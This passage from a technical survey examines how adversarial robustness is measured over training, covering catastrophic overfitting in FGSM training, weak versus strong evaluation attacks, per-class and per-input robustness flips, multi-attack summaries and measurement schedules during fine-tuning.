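Later studies reproduced the collapse and plotted FGSM accuracy next to PGD accuracy. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, saw it near epoch 13. Accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped abruptly on the test images, while accuracy under FGSM jumped on both training and test images. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer*, saw the collapse near epoch 30 without a random start and near epoch 180 with one, and describe FGSM accuracy approaching 100% as PGD accuracy falls to zero. The timing varies so much with the training recipe that a researcher can't know in advance which epoch to check.

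FGSM training computes the loss on one altered version of each picture, the one FGSM produces. Training can lower this loss either by making the network robust to every permitted change or by changing its outputs so that FGSM's single step no longer finds a change that causes an error.

Suppose a picture has one pixel, and an attack can change its value by up to 8. The network classifies the picture correctly when the change is 0 to 2 or 6 to 8, but wrongly in between. FGSM tests only a change of 8, where the network is correct, so the picture counts as robust. PGD with steps of 2 reaches a change of 4 on its second step and finds the error.

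Collapsed networks do look something like this. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli drew cross-sections of the regions that a network assigns to each class, and found that a new boundary appeared along the FGSM direction after the collapse, so that a small FGSM step did more damage than a full one. Wong and colleagues found that when PGD fooled a collapsed network, its changes to the input tended to lie inside the permitted range, whereas for a robust network they tended to lie near the edge of that range. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also got a collapse with a single-step version of DeepFool, another attack, though there the attack failed because its changes had become too small.

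A researcher who measured robustness with the training attack would therefore record the run's highest robustness during the collapse. The final value would be close to the best value, the maximum drawdown would be near zero, and the checkpoint with the highest FGSM accuracy would be a collapsed network. Anyone who knows this pattern would be suspicious of a sudden jump in FGSM accuracy, but without other measurements the jump looks like an improvement.

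Even with PGD measurements, a fall from 45% to zero at epoch 180 of 200 would lower the trajectory mean by only 4.5 points.

### What sets it off?

Wong and colleagues suspected that the collapse came from a lack of variety in the training examples. Without a random start, FGSM moves almost every pixel up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, so the network never trains on anything in between. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues instead that a random start helps because it makes the final change smaller on average, and the straight-line approximation behind FGSM is better over short distances. This explanation fits both the collapse at a step of 16/255 and the paper's finding that random starts stop helping at larger $\epsilon$. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli report that, in that paper's experiments, plain FGSM training failed above $\epsilon = 6/255$ and the version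 with random starts failed above 9/255.

But the size of the perturbation can't fully explain the collapse, because Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's own remedy makes the perturbation larger. They stopped clipping it to the limit after the FGSM step, and training then worked at limits up to 11/255. At 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 43.57% to 47.56%.

*ZeroGrad* (Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues, 2021) attributes the collapse to pixels whose gradient is close to zero. A tiny change in the weights can flip the sign of such a gradient, and FGSM then moves the pixel by the full step in the opposite direction. Leaving the 35% of pixels with the smallest gradients out of the FGSM step prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 and gave 47.55% robust accuracy, compared with 45.10% for ordinary FGSM with a random start. It didn't prevent robust overfitting when training continued for long after a cut in the learning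 rate, so a run that avoids the collapse still needs to be monitored for a gradual loss of robust accuracy.

### Collapses between two measurements

Random starts may let the network recover from the collapse rather than prevent it. Li, Jana and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, compared two 30-epoch runs with random starts. Measured once per epoch, one run looked healthy throughout and the other collapsed near epoch 26. When they measured the last five epochs of both runs every ten batches, they found that the seemingly healthy run had also collapsed but recovered within a few batches. An epoch on CIFAR-10 has about 390 batches of 128 images, so one measurement per epoch could easily miss such a brief collapse.

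Recovery became less reliable in longer runs. Li and colleagues trained with 25 different random seeds on a 100-epoch schedule, and none got past epoch 70 without a collapse. To test whether recovery was what mattered, they removed the random start and, whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images dropped suddenly, trained on PGD for a few batches before returning to FGSM. This run collapsed several times but still ended up robust, whereas ordinary training with random starts collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches.

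This is good evidence that a network can collapse during training and still succeed. If a paper measures robustness only once per epoch, its "no collapse" should therefore be read as "no collapse that lasted until the end of an epoch". The difference hardly matters to someone who uses only the last checkpoint, unless training stops during a brief drop.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a collapse. Accuracy under ten-step PGD, measured once per epoch, fell from 45% to 0.5% from one epoch to the next. Pan retrained the network with checkpoints every 25 batches and found that the drop took 75 batches. In another series, with checkpoints every 100 batches, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% between two consecutive checkpoints while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan's explanation is that the FGSM perturbations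 no longer did anything, so the network was effectively training on clean images.

The averaged weights, which Pan updated alongside the ones in training, kept 44–46% robustness throughout. Pan then measured training loss and robustness along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but robustness fell by 69–77% of its starting value. The training loss is therefore nearly useless for detecting the collapse.

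Pan found some warning of the collapse by comparing the direction of the training attack with the direction PGD takes. The cosine between them, which is 1 when two directions agree and 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. None of the once-per-epoch statistics Pan tried gave a consistent warning. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes another early sign, a few training images on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. Tracking this would take little extra computation, because FGSM training already computes the loss before and after the attack.

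Pan also used drawdown to detect collapse during training. After every epoch, a program computes the drawdown of PGD accuracy on held-out images and, if it exceeds a threshold, replaces the weights with their running average. A more elaborate single-step method had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without this reset, but collapsed in none of the four runs with it. The reset failed with plain FGSM training because, according to Pan, the running average eventually drifts along with the weights.

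Such networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals using statistics stored during training. Pan recomputed these statistics for each checkpoint before attacking it, and reports that the whole effect disappears without this step.

### Weak attacks mislead without a collapse too

A test attack can be unreliable even if it uses several steps. During Pan's collapse, accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, while the network failed under ten-step PGD. A researcher who switched from FGSM to the three-step attack would have wrongly become more confident that the network was robust.

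The choice of attack can also reverse a trend when robustness does not collapse. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) trained mixtures of one to five networks against ten-step PGD. A mixture picks one of its networks at random to classify each picture, so the attacker needs a change that fools as many of them as possible. Under 20-step PGD, mixtures of up to four networks were most robust around epoch 101, just after the first cut in the learning rate, as robust overfitting would predict. The mixture of five looked best at epoch 198, near the end of training.

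Under a stronger attack with 100 iterations, the same mixture's robust accuracy fell from 47.6% at epoch 101 to 45.3% at epoch 198, although a fifth network had seemed to stop the late decline. Anyone who chose the checkpoint by 20-step PGD would have picked epoch 198, which was 2.3 points worse under the stronger attack.

Meunier and colleagues suggest that overfitting may be greater against more powerful attacks, but leave the question open. Alternatively, the late mixture may have been harder to search, so that 20 steps missed more of the damaging changes at epoch 198 than at epoch 101. The two measurements can't separate these explanations, and they come from a single mixture. Either way, the 20-step curve is less reliable, because both attacks can only overestimate robustness and the lower figure is therefore closer to the truth.

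An attack with too small a search budget can also make a language model look more robust than it is. For this reason, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) used a large budget in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, which studies models that score texts, such as search models that rank passages and reward models that rate a chatbot's replies. Their attack edits a bad text until it outscores a good one, trying 256 candidate edits per step for up to 512 steps.

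Their results for reward models suggest how this happens. One attack swaps words for plausible alternatives. Adversarial training with several methods combined lowered its success rate only from 99.3% to 97.0%, but raised the average number of steps from 48.6 to 83.1. Training had mostly made the attack slower. Suppose, to simplify, that every attack on the untrained model needed 50 steps and every attack on the trained one needed 80. With a budget of 60 steps, the success rates would be 100% and 0%, and training would look like a complete defence. With 512 steps they would both be 100%. (With a budget of 40 they would both be 0%, so a small budget can hide a gain as well as exaggerate one.)

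The training attacks in that study made only one edit to each text. After a search model was trained against single edits chosen by gradient, repeated edits of the same kind still broke it every time, taking 18.4 steps on average instead of 16.2. Tamber and colleagues compared finished models, not checkpoints of one run, but the same distortion would affect a trajectory if attacks needed more steps to break later checkpoints but still succeeded almost as often.

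### One strong attack at every checkpoint

The attack used for measurement should therefore be strong, separate from the training attack, and identical at every checkpoint, with the same $\epsilon$, number of steps, step size and number of restarts. It also helps to fix the random starting points, as Pan did when following individual pictures, so that a luckier start can't cause a change between checkpoints.

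Compute limits how often a model can be tested during training, but a small test is practical every epoch. One epoch of FGSM training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures takes about 100,000 gradient computations. Running ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out pictures takes 10,000, so doing it every epoch adds about a tenth to the compute used for training. The test that Wong and colleagues used for their final results takes 500 gradient computations per picture, or five million for the 10,000 test pictures. That is as much as 50 epochs of FGSM training, so this test is practical for only a few checkpoints.

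The weak attack is still worth plotting, because the gap between the two curves is informative:

$$W(t) = R_{\text{weak}}(t) - R_{\text{strong}}(t).$$

If a picture counts as robust to the strong attack only when it also survives the weak one, then $R \leq R_{\text{strong}} \leq R_{\text{weak}}$, where $R$ is true robust accuracy. The weak attack therefore overestimates robustness by at least the gap $W$. Some gap is normal in a healthy run, since PGD finds changes that FGSM misses, but a sudden widening is a warning sign. In catastrophic overfitting, the gap widens because FGSM accuracy rises while PGD accuracy falls. Xie and colleagues measured a finer-grained gap, the distance between the network's outputs on FGSM-altered and PGD-altered pictures. It grew rapidly at the collapse, near epochs 30 and 180, and stayed stable in a network trained with PGD.

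Xie and colleagues then added this distance to the training loss as a penalty, which prevented the collapse in their runs. Because training with the penalty reduces the distance directly, the distance is no longer an independent warning of collapse, and the researcher needs to measure robustness with a different attack.

A narrow gap doesn't prove that a network is robust, since both attacks may miss the same damaging changes. 20-step PGD would pass for a strong attack in many papers, yet for the mixture of five networks, the checkpoint that scored best under it was the wrong one. The occasional stronger test should therefore cover checkpoints from several parts of the run. If Meunier and colleagues had tested only the checkpoint that scored best under 20-step PGD, they would have measured 45.3% and had no sign that an earlier checkpoint was better.

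## Losses inside a stable average: classes, attack types and single inputs

Even with one strong attack at every checkpoint, each point on a robustness trajectory is an average over the test inputs. If $n_k$ of the $N$ inputs belong to class $k$, and $R_k(t)$ is the robust accuracy on that class alone, then

$$R(t)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\,R_k(t).$$

Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, use the same identity to split a model's overall robustness score into one score per class.

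If robustness falls by $d$ points on a share $s$ of the inputs, $R(t)$ falls by only $sd$ points. With ten equal classes, a 30-point fall in one class lowers the average by 3 points, and a rise of about 3.3 points in each of the other nine cancels it. Without that rise, the same fall limited to the last tenth of the checkpoints lowers the trajectory mean by 0.3 points.

### Robustness by class

Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on six datasets and plotted each class's robustness on test pictures at different epochs in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*. The largest gaps between classes reached 40 to 50 points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and STL-10 (photographs in ten classes). On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, the largest gap was 6 points even though overall robustness was above 95%. On ImageNet, the gap grew during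 training to a final 80 points. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they plotted only 12 randomly chosen classes, so the gap across all classes could be larger.

These results show that the average describes many classes poorly, but not that any class became less robust late in training, since a gap also widens when the strongest class improves and the weakest stays the same. ImageNet was the only one of the six datasets that they trained with the three-stage method from *Fast Is Better Than Free*, and they attribute the gap's growth there to that method.

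The gap also depends on the attack. The following figures are for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 after plain adversarial training, in per cent.

| Class | Under FGSM | Under PGD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 73.7 | 63.8 | 9.9 |
| Automobile | 81.2 | 71.6 | 9.6 |
| Bird | 51.9 | 39.1 | 12.8 |
| Cat | 41.5 | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| Deer | 54.2 | 36.7 | 17.5 |
| Dog | 49.4 | 38.6 | 10.8 |
| Frog | 73.9 | 57.4 | 16.5 |
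| Horse | 72.5 | 59.5 | 13.0 |
| Ship | 78.5 | 63.1 | 15.4 |
| Truck | 78.5 | 66.8 | 11.7 |
| All | 65.5 | 52.1 | 13.4 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks lower accuracy mostly on the vulnerable classes. This is only partly true in percentage points, since frogs and ships lost more than dogs. It holds better in relative terms, with cats losing 39% of their accuracy under FGSM and automobiles 12%. Clearer evidence comes from a modified PGD attack, which rescales the model's outputs so that the search still finds a useful direction when several classes have similar scores. Against a network trained with MART, it lowered overall robust accuracy from 58.2% to 54.3%, but accuracy on cats fell from 35.4% to 26.3%. Testing with a slightly weak attack can therefore badly overstate accuracy on the weakest class while overstating the average by only a few points.

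An experiment by Tian and colleagues shows how an average can hide a loss in one class. Robust models often confuse cats and dogs. Under attack, a network trained with TRADES classified 262 of the 1,000 test pictures of cats correctly and 254 as dogs. The researchers retrained it with a much smaller robustness penalty for dogs only. Robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 33.6% on cats and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% on dogs. Together these two changes lower the ten-class average by only 0.15 points, although dogs lost 8.9. The experiment compared two training runs, but the same exchange could happen between two checkpoints.

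Shah and colleagues found similar weak spots in 22 finished models. They used each model's confidence to calculate how far an input can safely move, rather than attacking the model. Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and the more robust models tended to have wider gaps between classes. This fits the idea that gaps widen as robustness grows during training, but doesn't test it, because the models came from different training methods.

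### Stopping when the weakest class is at its best

To improve the weakest class, one can use early stopping to keep the checkpoint where $\min_k R_k(t)$ is highest, instead of the one with the highest average. Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023) tried both rules in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*. Choosing by the worst class improved that class, but not enough to consistently match a method that trains for it directly.

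Their training method picks the class of each training picture at random, shifting the odds towards classes with high loss. Half of the picks ignore the loss, so every class still gets picked sometimes. On CIFAR-10, under 20-step PGD, this raised robust accuracy on the worst class from 23.5% to 32.0% and lowered the average from 51.4% to 50.1%. Both networks were stopped at their best average robust accuracy.

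It makes sense that the stopping rule has a smaller effect, because it can only choose among the checkpoints that a run produced. If the cat class was never very robust during the run, no rule can find a checkpoint where it was.

Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, combined the two approaches. After each epoch they measure the loss $L_k$ for each class on held-out data and set that class's weight for the next epoch in proportion to

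$$\exp\Big(\eta\sum_{i=1}^{t}L_k(f^i)\Big),$$

where $f^i$ is the network after epoch $i$ and $\eta$ controls how quickly the weights shift. A class with a persistently high loss therefore gets more and more weight. (The average loss over all classes competes for weight as well.) At the end they choose among the epochs by the worst class's held-out loss. On CIFAR-10, under 100-step PGD, the worst class reached 36.6%, compared with 25.2% for TRADES, while the average fell from 51.69% to 49.13%. Since both the training and the choice of checkpoint take the worst class into account, these figures don't show how much each contributed.

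The minimum over classes can also miss losses. On CIFAR-100, Pethick and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training left the worst class at 0% robust accuracy, while the average was 28.2%. As long as one class remains at zero, the minimum stays at zero however much robustness the other 99 classes lose.

### Average, worst attack and union

The measurements so far use one attack at a time, but a real attacker may have several kinds available. There are three common ways to combine results across attacks.

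- Average robustness is the mean of the robust accuracies under the separate attacks.
- Worst-attack robustness is the lowest of those accuracies.
- Union robustness is the share of inputs that withstand every attack in the set.

Union robustness can't exceed worst-attack robustness, which can't exceed the average, but the three can still move in different directions. In an invented example, three attacks target 100 pictures at two checkpoints. At the earlier checkpoint, attack A fools pictures 1–30, B fools 31–60 and C fools 61–70. At the later one, A fools 1–10, B fools 31–70 and C fools 71 and 72.

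| Robust accuracy (%) | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 70 | 90 |
| Attack B | 70 | 60 |
| Attack C | 90 | 98 |
| Average | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Worst attack | 70 | 60 |
| Union | 30 | 48 |

An attacker who can only use attack B does better against the later checkpoint, but one who can try all three on every picture does worse. The relevant number therefore depends on the threat model. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) notes that an expected value is suitable when the defender knows how often attackers use each attack. Defenders rarely know this, and attackers can switch attacks once they notice which one works.

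A very hard attack can dominate the union and the worst-attack figure even when no known model resists it. Dai and colleagues therefore divide a model's accuracy under attack $P$ by $\mathrm{acc}^*(P)$, the accuracy of a network trained specifically against $P$:

$$\mathrm{CR}(h,P)=100\times\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}.$$

If the specialised network reaches 40% accuracy under an attack and the tested model reaches 20%, the ratio is 50%. Since the specialised network's accuracy stays fixed while the tested model trains, the ratio for any one attack rises and falls with the tested model's accuracy under that attack. The summary number is either the average or the lowest of the ratios for nine types of attack at 20 strengths each.

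### Elastic attacks succeed more as training goes on

To study the effect of training time, Dai and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, saved a checkpoint every five epochs, and attacked the checkpoints. The training attack limited changes by LPIPS, a distance that compares how another trained network responds to two pictures and is meant to reflect how different they look to a person. They repeated the run three times.

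The average ratio generally rose over the epochs, while the lowest ratio fell because of elastic attacks, which warp a picture by moving neighbouring pixels together. Robustness to most other attack types peaked at the end of training, but robustness to the LPIPS attack itself began to decline after about 100 epochs. The first cut in the learning rate came at about the same time, halfway through the run, so this looks like the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues described. A researcher who followed only the average would have missed both declines.

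Dai and colleagues then added elastic attacks to the training, using whichever of the LPIPS and elastic attacks gave the higher loss. This hardly changed the curves. Lack of training on elastic attacks therefore doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, unless the LPIPS attack nearly always gave the higher loss and the network still rarely trained on elastic ones.

They also trained networks against $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. The average ratio again rose while the lowest fell, but the lowest ratio fell within the first 50 epochs and then stayed roughly level. Their explanation is that a network guesses at the start of training, so it gets about 10% of CIFAR-10 pictures right under any attack. As it learns to use the content of the pictures, an attacker can exploit this, and accuracy under the worst attack falls to near zero. This early loss is rather artificial, but the maximum drawdown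 would count it if the early checkpoints were included, which is a good reason to leave out the warm-up.

With training on a mixture of $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the lowest ratio dropped within ten epochs and then kept declining gradually, again while the average rose. A rising average alongside a falling worst case was thus common to all the kinds of training they tried, but only some of the falls continued late into the run. (Language models can likewise become more resistant to one kind of attack and less resistant to another.)

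The lowest ratio is usually close to the bottom of the scale, which makes it a poor replacement for the average. Among the 16 published models that Dai and colleagues tested, the best average ratio was 67.76 and the best lowest ratio was 3.30. A ratio that low can barely fall further, so a collapse against another attack could go unnoticed. Plotting a separate curve for each type of attack is better, and it requires no attacks beyond those needed for the average.

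### Single inputs that become vulnerable

The average can hide losses even within a single class and for a single attack. Suppose a model withstands an attack on 600 of 1,000 test inputs. After more training, it withstands the attack on 100 inputs where it used to fail, but fails on 80 where it used to succeed, so the total rises to 620.

| Inputs | Robust after | Not robust after |
|---|---|---|
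| Robust before (600) | 520 | 80 |
| Not robust before (400) | 100 | 300 |

Robust accuracy rises from 60% to 62%, although 8% of all inputs become vulnerable. These inputs make up more than 13% of those that were robust before.

A negative flip is an input that an earlier model handled correctly and a later one gets wrong. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, extend the idea to attacks. In a robustness negative flip, an attack finds no damaging change to the input against the old model but finds one against the new model. Let $r_i$ be 1 if a model withstands the attack on input $i$ and 0 if not. The flip rate is then

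$$\mathrm{RNF}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i^{\text{old}}\,(1-r_i^{\text{new}}).$$

The attack runs afresh against each model.

The change in robust accuracy equals the share of inputs gained minus the flip rate, so when robust accuracy falls, the flip rate is at least as large as the fall. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, robust accuracy fell by 8.2 points from the best checkpoint to the last, which means at least 8.2% of the test images must have flipped. When average robust accuracy stays flat, however, the flip rate could be zero or very large.

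Angioni and colleagues measured flips between seven published CIFAR-10 models with different designs and training methods. They attacked 2,000 test pictures with 50 steps of an improved PGD, and treated every ordered pair of models as an update from an old model to a new one. When the new model was more robust, between 2.5% and 6.3% of the pictures flipped. The highest rate was for a pair whose robust accuracy rose from 58.45% to 59.35%. The new model in that pair gained 144 pictures and lost 126, a net gain of 18.

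These rates don't measure how many inputs flip between checkpoints of one run. Separately trained networks can disagree on many borderline pictures, while neighbouring checkpoints share most of what they have learned. The closest evidence comes from Wang and Ding, who found that a finished CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 10% of the altered pictures it had classified correctly earlier in training. However, they reused the old altered pictures instead of attacking the finished network again.

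Angioni and colleagues found that the new model correctly classified almost all the images in these robustness flips when they were not attacked, so tests on unaltered inputs would have missed almost all of the flips.

### Robustness-congruent adversarial training

To reduce the flips, Angioni and colleagues fine-tune the new model, meaning that they train it a little further from its existing weights. Ideally, they would minimise the overall error under attack while keeping the error on the old model's robust inputs below a small limit. They show that adding such a limit doesn't worsen the usual rate at which a learning method approaches the best available model as the data grow. In practice they replace the limit with a penalty:

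$$\min_f\sum_i\max_{x_i'}\Big[\gamma\,\ell(f(x_i'),y_i)+\alpha\,D\big(f(x_i'),f^{\text{new}}(x_i')\big)+\beta\,\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y^{\text{old}}(x_i')=y_i\big]\,D\big(f(x_i'),f^{\text{old}}(x_i')\big)\Big].$$

Here $x_i'$ is an altered version of training picture $x_i$ within the attacker's limit, $D$ is half the squared distance between two models' outputs, $\hat y^{\text{old}}$ is the old model's predicted class, and $\alpha+\beta+\gamma=1$. The $\gamma$ term is ordinary adversarial training. The $\alpha$ term keeps the fine-tuned model close to the new model it started from, to preserve the improvement. The $\beta$ term pulls the fine-tuned model towards the old model's output, but only on altered pictures that the old model classifies correctly. Within one run, an earlier checkpoint could serve as the old model, although they didn't test this.

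The method's benefit was small, and the evidence that it prevents flips is much weaker than the evidence that flips occur. Over ten CIFAR-10 updates, the average flip rate was 0.18 points lower than with simply switching to the new model, but in three of the ten it was higher. Over four ImageNet updates, the reported average reduction was 0.66 points, although the individual results average 0.57. The paper's estimated standard deviation for a flip rate is about 0.5 points, so many of the individual differences could be chance.

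Preventing regressions only on unaltered inputs can make a model much less robust. An older method, used for comparison, does this by pulling the new model towards the old model's answers on unaltered pictures. In one CIFAR-10 update, it reduced negative flips on those pictures from 3.27% to 1.12% and more than halved the error rate on them. But robust accuracy fell from 59.35% to 15.95%, and robustness flips rose from 5.25% to 40.35%.

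### What finer slices cost

Robust accuracy is noisier for a single class than for the whole test set because it is measured on fewer inputs. In three repeated runs of their method on CIFAR-10, Pethick and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.08 points for average robust accuracy and 5.15 points for the worst class. With other settings, the standard deviation for the worst class was 1.4 or 3.3 points, still several times that for the average. A 5-point drop in the worst class from one checkpoint to the next may therefore be mostly noise, but a drop of that size in the average is hard to dismiss.

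The theory in Li and Liu's paper gives the same warning. Their upper bound on the worst class's true loss under attack, given its loss on the training data, includes the term

$$3B\sqrt{\frac{K\log(2/\delta)}{2|\mathcal{S}|}},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss, $K$ the number of classes, $|\mathcal{S}|$ the total number of training inputs and $\delta$ the accepted chance that the bound fails. For the average over all inputs, the same term appears without the $K$. Ten equal classes therefore make this term about three times as large, and a hundred make it ten times as large.

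Some single inputs flip between checkpoints only because the attack's starting points are random. Attacking one checkpoint twice with different starting points gives a baseline flip rate to compare with the rate between checkpoints.

There is also a good case for the plain average when every failure does the same harm, whatever the class or input, because only the total number of failures then matters. In the invented example above, the later model fails on 380 inputs instead of 400, so it is better despite its 80 flips. By this standard, improving the worst class can even be a mistake. On the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, Li and Liu's method has 114 fewer failures than TRADES in the worst class but 256 more overall.

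Some errors often do more harm than others. Pethick and colleagues give the example of a road-sign system with 99% average accuracy that never recognises a stop sign. In malware detection, an example used by Angioni and colleagues, a flip can let through a malicious program that the old model blocked, and users who relied on the old model have no reason to expect this. If an attacker can choose the target, most attempts will go to the weakest class or use the most effective attack. The plain average then overstates how often the model will withstand an attack, even if every successful attack does the same damage.

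## How often to measure: fine-tuned vision models and continual learning

A model can gain robustness and lose it again between two measurements, as in the FGSM runs whose collapses lasted only a few batches. Breaking the robustness figure down by class or by input won't reveal such a change. The spacing of the measurements also affects their average, even when each measurement is accurate.

### Robustness while a pretrained model adapts

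Fine-tuning takes a network that has already learned from a large, general set of images and trains it further on a smaller task. The network often needs only a few epochs, so measuring once per epoch gives a very short curve. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, tracked robustness by the step instead, where a step is one update of the weights. (This is a different Li from the one who studied the brief FGSM collapses.)

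Their model was ViT-Base, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and calculates how they relate to one another. It was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million images in 21,843 classes. They adapted it in seven ways. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, while linear probing updates only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. The other five methods train between 0.07% and 3.97% as many weights as the model has. BitFit changes only the constants the network adds to its signals, LoRA adds small matrices to the attention layers, Adapter and Compacter insert small modules, and (IA)³ rescales internal signals.

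The five datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-256 (photographs in 256 classes), CUB-200 (200 species of bird) and Stanford Dogs (120 breeds). The attack was 15-step PGD with a limit of 1/255, an eighth of the limit in most of the CIFAR-10 experiments above. None of the models had adversarial training, so a larger limit would probably have left little robustness to track.

On Caltech-256, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps with BitFit, LoRA, Adapter and full fine-tuning. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10% by convergence, with much of the loss coming after clean accuracy had almost stopped improving. The decline was slightly more gradual with LoRA and Adapter. Robustness also rose and then fell on the other datasets, peaking in the first three epochs. The fall was mild on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes all appear in ImageNet-21k,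 and steep on the bird, dog and Caltech-256 images.

Li and colleagues also tried Places365, a set of about 1.8 million pictures of scenes. Robustness there peaked at about 5%, which was too low to show a trend because it could fall by at most about 5 points.

Their explanation is that the network first adapts its general features to the new task, which helps both accuracy and robustness, and later picks up features that predict the class well but are easy for an attacker to change. They support this with a simple model. Each input has $d$ weak features with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $y$ is the class, either $+1$ or $-1$. The pretrained classifier gives each feature a weight of $1/d$, and fine-tuning adds another $1/d$ to $k$ of them. They calculate that 99% accuracy then requires

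$$\eta \geq \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}}.$$

By this derivation, changing more weights lets the network reach the same accuracy with weaker features, which are more vulnerable. But the calculation treats the $k$ additions as if they came from new, independent features. In full fine-tuning $k=d$, so every weight doubles, which changes no predictions. The measured curves are better evidence of a trade-off than this derivation, although they don't show which features the network used.

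Robustness to natural changes in the images can also peak during fine-tuning. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, used no attacks. They tested models on images from a different source than the training data and compared the result with what a trend across many other models would predict:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{out}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)\big).$$

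Here $\mathrm{acc}_{\text{in}}$ is accuracy on the usual test images, $\mathrm{acc}_{\text{out}}$ is accuracy on the shifted ones, and $\beta$ is the trend. Measured at every epoch, this advantage rose and then shrank, in most cases to nothing. Both accuracies kept increasing, so plotting only them would have hidden the decline. Training on some of the old data alongside the new kept ImageNet accuracy at 63% instead of 39% in one experiment, but it didn't preserve the advantage.

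Li and colleagues found that accuracy on shifted images levelled off without falling much. This is compatible with the earlier result because they measured plain accuracy, not accuracy relative to a trend.

### Most of the measurements in the first 5% of training

Li and colleagues measured robustness every 50 steps up to step 700, every 1,000 steps up to step 3,000, and every 6,000 steps after that. They chose this schedule because the model changes fastest at the beginning and attacks take a lot of compute. They report about 2,100 robustness assessments and about 2,100 GPU-hours for fine-tuning with adversarial tracking, which averages roughly one GPU-hour per assessment, including the training.

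The schedule is sensible for drawing a curve, but it distorts a plain average. If the measurements are at steps 0, 50, 100 and so on up to 700, and then at 1,700, 2,700, 8,700 and 14,700, then 15 of the 19 fall in the first 5% of training.

The following numbers are invented but follow the pattern Li and colleagues report for Caltech-256. Robust accuracy at the first 15 measurements is 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 19, 22, 24, 25, 25, 24, 24, 23, 23 and 22%. The table shows how much each later measurement counts towards the two means.

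| Step | Robust accuracy (%) | Weight in plain mean (%) | Weight in time-weighted mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 650 (14 measurements) | 0 to 25 | 73.7 | 4.6 |
| 700 | 22 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| 1,700 | 15 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| 2,700 | 12 | 5.3 | 23.8 |
| 8,700 | 10 | 5.3 | 40.8 |
| 14,700 | 10 | 5.3 | 20.4 |

The plain mean is $318/19 = 16.7\%$. The time-weighted mean is 11.6%, which is the area under the straight lines between measurements (171,000 percentage-point steps) divided by 14,700 steps. The model was at 12% or below for more than 80% of its training, so the plain mean gives a poor idea of its usual robustness.

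A comparison with an imaginary run that stays at 25% from step 400 onwards shows how much of the decline each mean captures.

| Summary | With the decline | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 16.7 | 20.0 | 3.3 |
| Time-weighted mean | 11.6 | 24.7 | 13.1 |
| Final value | 10.0 | 25.0 | 15.0 |

A decline that lasted for almost the whole run lowers the plain mean by only 3.3 points, because this schedule takes only 21% of its measurements after step 700, which is 95% of the training. In the bound $fd$ from the first section, $f$ is the share of measurements, not of training time.

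Without the five warm-up measurements before step 250, the plain mean gets worse, rising to 19.9%, while the time-weighted mean hardly changes, at 11.7%. If most of the measurements came at the end of training instead, the plain mean would exaggerate a late loss.

The time-weighted mean also has weaknesses. The measurement at step 8,700 has 41% of the weight, so a 5-point error there moves the mean by 2 points, compared with 0.3 for the plain mean. The time-weighted mean also assumes that robustness changed linearly over each 6,000-step gap between measurements. It works well here only because the decline began early, and a fall near the end of training would hardly change it.

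Sparse measurements can also make the drop look smaller. On the invented curve, the best-minus-final gap is 15 points. Measuring only every 1,000 steps would give a best value of about 20% and a gap of about 10 points, because the peak came between steps 0 and 1,000.

### A summary that ignores the order of events

To compare the seven methods, Li and colleagues plot every measured checkpoint by its accuracy and robustness. They keep only the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beats on both measures, which form a Pareto frontier. They extend the two ends of the frontier to the axes and calculate the area it encloses. A larger area means a method offered better combinations of accuracy and robustness at some time during training.

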